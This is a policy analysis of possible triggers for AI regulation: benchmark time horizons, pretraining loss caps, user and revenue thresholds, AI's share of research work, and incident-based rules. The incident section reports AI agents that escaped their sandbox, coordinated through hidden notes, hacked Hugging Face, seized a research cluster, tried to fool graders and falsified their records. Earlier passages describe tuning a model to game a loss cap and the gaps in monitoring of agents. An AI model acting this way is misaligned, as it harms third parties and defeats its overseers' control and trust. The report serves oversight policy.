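Outsiders could not fully repeat METR's tests because METR keeps some tasks private. ErnestScribbler had to ask for the data needed to check whether the people timed on the harder tasks were more skilled. Old models can also become unavailable, which is partly why METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models when it changed its tasks in January 2026. A court checking a disputed measurement two years later might find that nobody could still run the model, unless the rule required the developer to keep a copy.

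METR also doesn't promise to test every model. A test takes at least one to two weeks, and METR has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time-horizon estimate. A law that relied on METR's published figures would not have applied to those models.

The biggest gap in a trigger tied to published scores is that it would miss any model that only the developer's own staff can use. Outsiders can test such a model only if the developer gives them access, and METR's policy is to publish a time horizon only after a model is public. METR tested Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added the result to its page on 8 May. A developer can run the same tests itself at any time, but others would have to trust that it had not tuned the model to the tests or withheld its score.

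## Pretraining loss as a shared limit between companies

Time horizons and the ECI describe finished models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which a developer can measure during the first stage of a model's training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December that loss was worth tracking but had serious drawbacks as a limit.

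### How to calculate it

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

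perplexity = e^loss

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p₁ is the probability the model assigned to the first token. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so companies often report it as log-perplexity.

Suppose the test text is "I really like chocolate", each word is one token, and the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms add up to about 4.6, so the loss, which is their average, is about 1.15 and the perplexity is about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, but no model can achieve that on real text, because several words would often make sense.

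The loss depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Suppose a second model's tokenizer splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.125 and 0.8. The whole word still has a probability of 0.1 and the logarithms still add up to 4.6, but there are five tokens, so the loss falls to 0.92 and the second model looks better, although both predict the sentence equally well.

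Dividing the total loss by the text's length in bytes, the units in which computers store characters, removes this problem. The sentence takes up 23 bytes, so both models have a loss of 0.20 per byte.

Loss per byte still depends on the test text. A model may predict repetitive program code much better than conversation, and a developer that adds more code to its training data will improve most on code. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) objects to Pachocki's proposal partly because tokenizers, vocabularies and test texts all change the result. Companies could largely overcome that objection by measuring loss per byte on the same text. This would not address the paper's other objection, that predicting text well is a poor guide to what an agent will do once it has access to other systems.

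### OpenAI's figures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. He thinks people should therefore follow progress in AI by following progress in prediction. He published OpenAI's figures even though they show competitors where the company stands.

The figures cover 13 base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages. OpenAI tested them all on the same text, taken from its own code and kept out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. In perplexity, the whole range runs only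 from 2.7 to 2.0.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) and a colleague fitted two straight lines to these figures. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one, which would leave little time to negotiate a limit in between.

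The size of the acceleration is uncertain. OpenAI acknowledged that its test text was small, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the company might not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer divided the same text into 5% fewer tokens, the loss of a model that predicted no better would rise from 0.91 to 0.96. That would hide about two years of progress at the earlier rate and exaggerate the later acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artifact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubted this.

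Anthropic has since published its own loss curve. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, the curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model's loss is much lower. Anthropic measured loss on its own code, so only the slope of its curve, not the level, can be compared with OpenAI's.

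### The proposed limits

Pachocki suggested that developers commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached "a certain concrete milestone", which he did not specify (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

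On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued more broadly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and thought the first threshold should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

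Constantin points out that OpenAI's post did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh for a first proposal, but OpenAI has so far offered only an indicator.

Loss is useful as an indicator because developers can forecast it before a training run and measure it before the model learns to act as an agent. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a compute threshold does not. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The American state laws might therefore not cover those models, but a limit on loss could.

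Knowing what a given loss means for safety is much harder. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki himself acknowledged that loss was only weakly linked to practical tests and that nobody knows how low it can go. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's text were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error, but only 13% if it were 0.30. In the weapons example, a low loss on program code would not show whether a model could guide a novice.

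### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He was most concerned that AI might improve itself without human oversight, and he thought a limit based on loss alone had three drawbacks.

The most basic problem is that pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report by oaoage, lists the figures.

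| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his proposal, so he and Kaplan agree that models can improve without a lower pretraining loss. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved greatly through training after pretraining.

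Kaplan next objected that developers could manipulate the measure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, explains that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model.

Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite, because the model would give that token a probability of zero. Auditors would notice this at once, but a subtler version might be less obvious. If a developer trained a model to give a probability of one in a million to some odd tokens that made up 1% of the test text, the loss would rise by about 0.13. That would hide around ten months of progress even at the 2026 rate, and a little further training could undo the change.

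To catch such tricks, Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company had hidden. They admit that what counts as cheating may be unclear. A company might have good reasons to change its tokenizer, or to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and either change could affect the loss.

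Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit could slow progress but make the resulting models more dangerous.

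He would therefore track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This partly answers Mowshowitz, who had complained four days earlier that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative to perplexity. The reports of Kaplan's reply do not give thresholds for the new measures. Outsiders would need access to the company to measure a model's ability to evade monitoring or the speedup in AI research.

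### How much a cap would slow progress

If loss stopped falling, models would still improve through later training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. They ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each base model himself, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted the formula

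ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

He fitted the constants a, b and c to the data. The constant c is the yearly rise in score among models with the same loss, which he estimated at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over a similar period, so models at a fixed loss improved about 52% as fast (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

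Ivanov used nine sets of text, all written after the models' training data ended, and grouped them into web pages, code and miscellaneous material. The result changed little between groups. This is some evidence against another criticism of OpenAI's curve, that testing on code makes recent models look better than they are because developers now train them on more code.

If the result applied to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, from 27 points over two years to about 14 for the best models. Ivanov doesn't see this as a reason to reject the cap, since half speed may be better than full speed and could even be the right pace.

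Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to developers under a cap, and it could be wrong in either direction. None of the developers he studied was working under one. A company that could no longer improve its pretraining would probably move people and computing power to reinforcement learning, so progress at a fixed loss could speed up. A new technique could also bring a sudden gain, as when OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3 and gained 22 points in less than a year at almost the same loss. At Ivanov's rate, that gain would take more than three years. His sample contains only reasoning models, so it starts after that change.

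However, some open-weight developers may have trained on the outputs of closed models with lower loss. Some of the 6.9 points would then have come from better pretraining at other companies, which a cap on all companies would prevent. Pretraining may also account for more of OpenAI's progress since its loss began to fall faster, in which case a cap would slow the company by more than half.

A cap would also let companies keep looking for better pretraining methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. Someone could steal the methods, or a company could use them all at once if it broke the agreement or the limit was relaxed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic raised the same problem. Larsen and colleagues would prefer a cap that also limited research into pretraining methods, although compliance with that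 limit would be harder to check than the loss of a finished base model.

Even so, they support the simplest version, in which companies agree not to train models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They already want AI development to slow down, so they do not need to know at what loss a danger begins. But they think existing base models may be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, so a lasting slowdown would need other limits too.

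### What outsiders could check

Outsiders cannot currently confirm any of the losses that OpenAI and Anthropic have published for their own closed models. The test texts and base models are private. Customers can use a model only after reinforcement learning has changed its token probabilities, so they can't recover the original loss. A sudden rise in a model's benchmark scores would not confirm a lower loss, since o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. Ivanov could make his own measurements only because the developers he studied had released their base models.

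Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test text for all the leading companies. Getting everyone to use it properly would be harder. The tester would have to measure loss per byte and give every model the same amount of preceding text, because models usually predict better with more of it.

The text would also have to be long enough to measure the average loss precisely. If the losses on individual tokens were independent and had a standard deviation of 2, the average over 10,000 tokens would have a standard error of 0.02, which is about a year's progress at the rate before 2026. Over a million tokens, it would be 0.002. The losses on neighbouring tokens in real text are not independent, so the tester would need more tokens than this calculation gives.

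If companies agreed to keep pretraining loss above a set limit, a developer that knew the test text could train its model to predict that text badly and stay above the limit. The tester would therefore have to keep the text secret and replace it regularly with newer writing, in case some of it had entered the models' training data. A model's loss would differ from one text to the next, so developers would need to keep their old base models for the tester to measure again.

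The test also requires running the model on the secret text. Sending the text to the developer would reveal it, while sending the weights to the tester would risk the loss of the developer's most valuable property. Embedded evaluators could run the test on the developer's own computers, as long as the developer could not record the text. They would also have to confirm that the base model they tested was the one the developer went on to develop further.

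The tester could then publish only whether each model was above or below the limit. Rivals would have a finding that did not come from the developer, and they would learn less about its progress than OpenAI has already disclosed about its own.

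## Users, revenue and AI's share of research work as indicators

The harm a model does depends partly on how many people use it and what they let it do, which training compute, benchmark scores and pretraining loss don't measure. Suppose one person in ten million would try to make a weapon if a model could guide them. A model with 100,000 users would have about a 1% chance of reaching even one such person. A model with 159 million users, about as many as OpenAI reports for ChatGPT in the European Union each month, would reach about 16. Even with a single user, a model that is allowed to change a company's code or move its money can do more damage than one that only answers questions.

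### Revenue and business users

California, New York and Illinois reserve the heaviest duties in their frontier laws for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue threshold spares companies that would struggle to pay for compliance, but revenue is a weak indicator of danger. A well-funded company with no product could train a model above the compute threshold, use it only for its own research, and never count as a large developer.

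California counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, so the threshold can take effect late. Suppose a developer earns $20 million in January and its monthly revenue grows by 10% a month. By September it is earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year, but its total for the year is only about $428 million, which is below the $500 million threshold. It therefore doesn't count as a large developer during the next year and becomes one only in the January after that.

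Companies can also count the same sales in different ways. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue (usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $70 billion. In October, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that this figure included the full value of sales through partners, which is how Anthropic counts them. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

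Either figure is at least a hundred times the state threshold, but the method could determine whether a smaller company crosses it. If customers pay a cloud company $600 million to use a developer's model, and the cloud company keeps a quarter, the developer's revenue is $600 million by one method and $450 million by the other. The word "gross" in California's law may not settle which method applies, because under American accounting rules that depends on which company controls the service before the customer receives it.

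Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can add a model below the compute threshold to its list of models with systemic risk, and one criterion is the model's reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission also weighs other criteria, such as the model's capabilities, so reaching 10,000 users does not trigger the duties by itself. A bakery that uses a model to write menus counts the same as an electricity company that lets one run its grid, and the count may miss businesses that download an open-weight model without registering.

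### Counting users under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, uses the number of users as a trigger. Services with an average of at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must assess the risks they pose to society, reduce them and pay for independent audits.

Every online platform and search engine above a minimum size must publish, every six months, its average number of monthly users over the previous six months. If the average reaches the threshold of 45 million, the Commission designates the service, which then has four months to comply. The Commission can also use other information, so a company can't avoid designation by publishing nothing. When a service is growing fast, the average lags behind its current number of users. If a chatbot's monthly users rose steadily from 20 million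 to 70 million over six months, its average would only just reach 45 million.

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock and also lets other sellers use its site. Only the second activity makes it a platform under the law, so Zalando argued that people who bought only from Zalando itself should not count. It had estimated from the other sellers' share of sales that about 30 million users should count, while the Commission counted all 83 million.

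The EU's General Court ruled for the Commission in September 2025. Zalando could not tell which of its users had seen other sellers' offers, so the Commission was entitled to treat all of them as having seen some (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal*, 2025). Zalando said it would appeal and maintained that its business posed no systemic risk (Brandstätter, *Zalando to appeal court judgement on EU digital service law categorization*, 2025). Drafters of AI rules could take the court's approach, for instance by requiring a developer whose records do not separate safety research from other research to count all of it as the restricted kind.

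Amazon had reported more than 45 million users but challenged the threshold itself, arguing that the law violated its rights, including its freedom to conduct a business, its property rights and its right to equal treatment (Pingen 2025, in *GC*). The General Court (2025) dismissed the case in November. It accepted that the duties interfered with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business, but found the interference justified by the risks that very large marketplaces can pose, such as spreading illegal products. The Commission did not have to prove in either case that the particular shop was dangerous, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a simple numerical trigger for AI, at least in Europe.

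The Commission has since designated one AI chatbot, ChatGPT. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. According to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), the legal question was whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* reported that the Commission aimed to decide by the end of March 2026. The decision came on 31 August, by which time OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users, more than three times the threshold. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives the compliance deadline as January 2027.

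The Commission therefore took about ten months to act on a published figure that was already far above the threshold. The delay came from deciding what kind of service ChatGPT was, so a more accurate user count would not have shortened it. The threshold also applies to a service, not the model behind it, so someone who uses an OpenAI model through another company's app does not count as a ChatGPT user.

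### AI's share of the work inside the companies

Customer counts leave out use inside AI companies, where thousands of copies of a model may be helping to build the next one. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argued that benchmarks may not reflect how far AI has automated research in practice, and proposed measuring the automation and its effects directly.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three public measurements: how much AI research and development AI carries out, how well people and software oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published its methods and its own first values so that other companies could do the same. The table follows a Korean summary by 박정환 (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*,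 which also lists what outsiders would need to verify each measurement.

| Measurement | First values | Needed for an outside check |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of research and development, August 2026 | AI led 26% of the work and did at least a collaborator's share in over 90%; it did none fully autonomously | A common method, and a third party or another company's model to check the model that graded the work |
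| Oversight of agents, August 2026 | Monitors covered 100% of agents' actions and blocked 0.002%; people reviewed about 50 cases a week | Detection rates for known misbehaviour, and independent attempts to get past the monitors |
| Allocation of compute, 13–20 July 2026 | Safety work took 6% of research compute, and 12% of the compute for research that AI led | Published definitions of the categories, and a second run of the classifier on a random sample |

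Anthropic estimated that AI "leads" 26% of its research work by having a model grade the work on an automation scale based on one from Epoch AI. AI "leads" when a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while the AI does most of the work. *Claude已"主导"Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, a Chinese news report by 杨, puts the share below 1% in February. The share rose to 26% in six months, but that figure depends heavily on where the grader draws the line between leading and collaborating. At least 64% of the work was in the grade just below. If a more generous grader moved a quarter of that work up, the share would rise from 26% to at least 42% with no change in the work itself.

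The second measurement matters because about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform alone. In August the monitors checked more than a billion decisions and, 杨 reports, blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. People reviewed only a couple of hundred cases in that time. The proportion blocked leaves out whatever the monitors failed to notice, so it is not an error rate. A monitor that approved everything would also have 100% coverage. A useful trigger would need to use the detection rate, which an outside team could measure by having agents misbehave on purpose and counting how often the monitors caught them.

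For the third, Anthropic sorted a week's computing into categories. One week may not be typical, since a large training run that started or ended in that week would change every share. Safety's share can also rise without any extra safety work. If Anthropic had halved its other research computing and left safety computing alone, safety's share would have risen from 6% to about 11%. A rule meant to protect safety research would therefore need to set a minimum amount of computing as well as a minimum share.

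A rule meant to slow AI progress would limit the share of computing that a company uses for research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chip-hours and purpose of every computing job and publish the totals. In their example, a company under a pacing agreement cuts research into new capabilities from 66% of its computing to 20% and uses just over half to serve customers. They think a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version of this accounting, but that further checks could limit the error to about 6% of computing. With an error of that size, it would be easy to confirm a cut from 66% to 20% but hard to confirm one from 25% to 20%.

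### Why more automation may not mean faster research

Google DeepMind's experience suggests that AI's share of research work is a poor measure of how much it speeds up that work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development but had not significantly accelerated the whole process. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed its new model's unusually high capability score to more computing and investment.

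These findings are compatible with each other. If writing code takes up 20% of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project speeds up by a factor of only 1.25, because the other 80% of the time still goes to work such as waiting for experiments to finish and deciding what to try next. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reported that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but that the company did not expect overall progress to increase as much as those measures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

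A trigger set at, say, AI writing 80% of a company's code could therefore fire long before AI sped up research much. It could also fire too late if AI contributed a few decisive ideas but little code. The share of work is a better reason to look more closely at whether research is speeding up, which can itself be hard to establish. In late November, less than two months after Google's report, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the company had sped up since the report or he was judging by a looser standard.

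### What outsiders can confirm now

Revenue is the easiest of these indicators to confirm for companies listed on a stock exchange, because they must publish audited accounts. For private companies, outsiders depend on leaks and announcements, and OpenAI's missing $20 billion shows how misleading those can be.

User numbers under the Digital Services Act are public, but the companies count their own users. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the Commission relied on figures that OpenAI, Reddit and Roblox had declared. Surveys and estimates of web traffic could probably expose a company that declared 40 million users when it had 159 million, but not one that declared 44 million when it had 46 million. In such a case, the Commission can demand the underlying data. The count of business users used in the AI Act also comes from the developer's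 own records.

Outsiders currently have only Anthropic's word for all three of its measurements. The company called computing one of the "most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). That is true of total computing, which outsiders can estimate from buildings and chip sales, but only the company's logs show how it is divided between safety and other research. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators from several organisations verify the figures, but access alone will not make the evidence public. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR relied on most heavily (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

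More precise claims would help in the meantime. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* asked Anthropic to state exactly how it had measured an earlier figure for AI-written code and what the figure included. It placed more trust in specific claims made in the technical documents that accompany a model, because those have more safeguards against false statements. It also noted that Anthropic has a reason to exaggerate AI's progress.

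One measure that Chan and colleagues propose is the share of a company's research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, rather than to people. This may be easier to audit because auditors already examine both kinds of spending. The capital share should rise if AI replaces researchers, but it would also rise if a company bought more chips for larger experiments. A rise could therefore justify an inspection but would not show that AI was doing the research.

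## Observed incidents as triggers

Compute, benchmark scores and user numbers all rise over time, so drafters have to choose a threshold at which an obligation begins, and people can dispute both the threshold and the measurement. An obligation can instead begin when a specific event occurs. For example, if a model breaks into a computer system without permission, a rule could require its developer to stop testing it until an outside body has found the cause. Voters can understand such a rule without knowing technical measures such as perplexity.

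Events can also change the minds of people who already follow the subject closely. An investigator of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face wrote *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and, in its subtitle, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last.

By the time an incident occurs, the danger has already arrived. Somebody also has to notice and report the incident, and drafters have to agree on how serious it must be to count as a trigger. The attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, raised all of these difficulties.

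### The attack on Hugging Face

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. Each agent, a copy of a model that can run programs, had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

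Agents had been getting around such limits for weeks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they began leaving one another notes in a shared software store during training in May, and also used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this late that month. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage in the store, but the managers who handled it didn't realise that agents had been communicating through the store. They had the store rebuilt, which happened to erase the notes, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

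The next day, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in the rebuilt store. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they believed that the grading software would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the software didn't check this, but the agents spent days trying to fool it anyway, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

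The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day it found a way to get files from the company's servers. In all, about 700 agents took part. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to continue or join. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

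Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. The agents were still active, and by 19 July they had full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. A security alert that day started an investigation that led OpenAI to the agents, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

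The direct damage was small. The intruders accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI set the dates the outside investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could redact any non-public information. The investigators had to rely heavily on AI to read the agents' records, which ran to millions of tokens each. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. A regulator deciding on a restriction would want to know both.

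### What followed

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models. The pause lasted two weeks, though the largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI had promised in its safety framework to pause development once a model reached "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a condition based on a capability rating rather than an incident. An unreleased model called Astra, which had no part in the attack, had just reached that level. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

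One of those safeguards is itself an if-then commitment triggered by an incident. When monitoring software raises a severe alert, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff are therefore expected to pause even when they are unsure whether the alert is real, a rule that is easier to accept for one training run than for a whole company.

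The attack also changed what people outside OpenAI asked for. Safety experts published a letter calling on countries to coordinate the pace of development, and Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons for pacing. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

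On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He argued that the company had knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about its safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from these practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI company has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

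No rule written beforehand turned the attack into an automatic restriction. Four months later, California was still asking a court to impose one.

### What counts as a reportable incident

SB 53 was the only one of the three state frontier laws in force in July. It requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The table compares the attack with the definition of a critical safety incident in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025).

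| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property | Far less damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
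| A model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last row is arguable because at least 7% of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined had falsified part of those records, but in the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the grading software, not people. A state emergency official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. LawAI, which analysed the three state laws, found it "far from clear" whether the attack had to be reported. The reporting duty also applies only to frontier models, so nothing the two models did would have been reportable if both had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

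From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident, which it defines much as California does. The broader definition that the legislature passed in 2025 covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attack would probably have met that definition.

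California's definition grades severity mostly by the harm done. That is easy to establish, but the definition can leave out a near miss. New York's earlier definition graded severity by what an event revealed about future harm, so it could have covered the attack, but people would have argued about what counted as evidence. Amodei also judged the attack by what it revealed about future harm. He thought the damage was minimal but that a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could have caused a catastrophe.

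Even a reported incident may not be publicly checkable. Californians cannot obtain incident reports through public records requests. The state shares them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, and will start publishing summaries in 2027, according to CalMatters (2025).

### California's order against Waymo

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026, after three of the cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another tried to pass highway patrol officers holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department called this an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said that the Highway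 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

Waymo's own published analyses have found that its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. A rule that restricted driverless cars only when they crashed more often than people did would not have applied to them.

The figures are compatible with the order because an average over all roads can conceal a fault that appears only at freeway construction sites, and cars could drive into such sites many times before they hit a worker. The incidents pointed to a fault of this kind. The order may still have been a false alarm in its effect on safety, because it could cause more injuries than it prevented if passengers switched to human drivers who crash more often.

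The department could act quickly because driverless car companies need its permission to operate and it did not have to wait for an injury. The restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). No American agency has a comparable power over the training of frontier models. An incident trigger for AI could give a regulator the power to restrict a model after a defined type of event and to require the developer to show that it had fixed the cause.

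### Conditions that may already have been met

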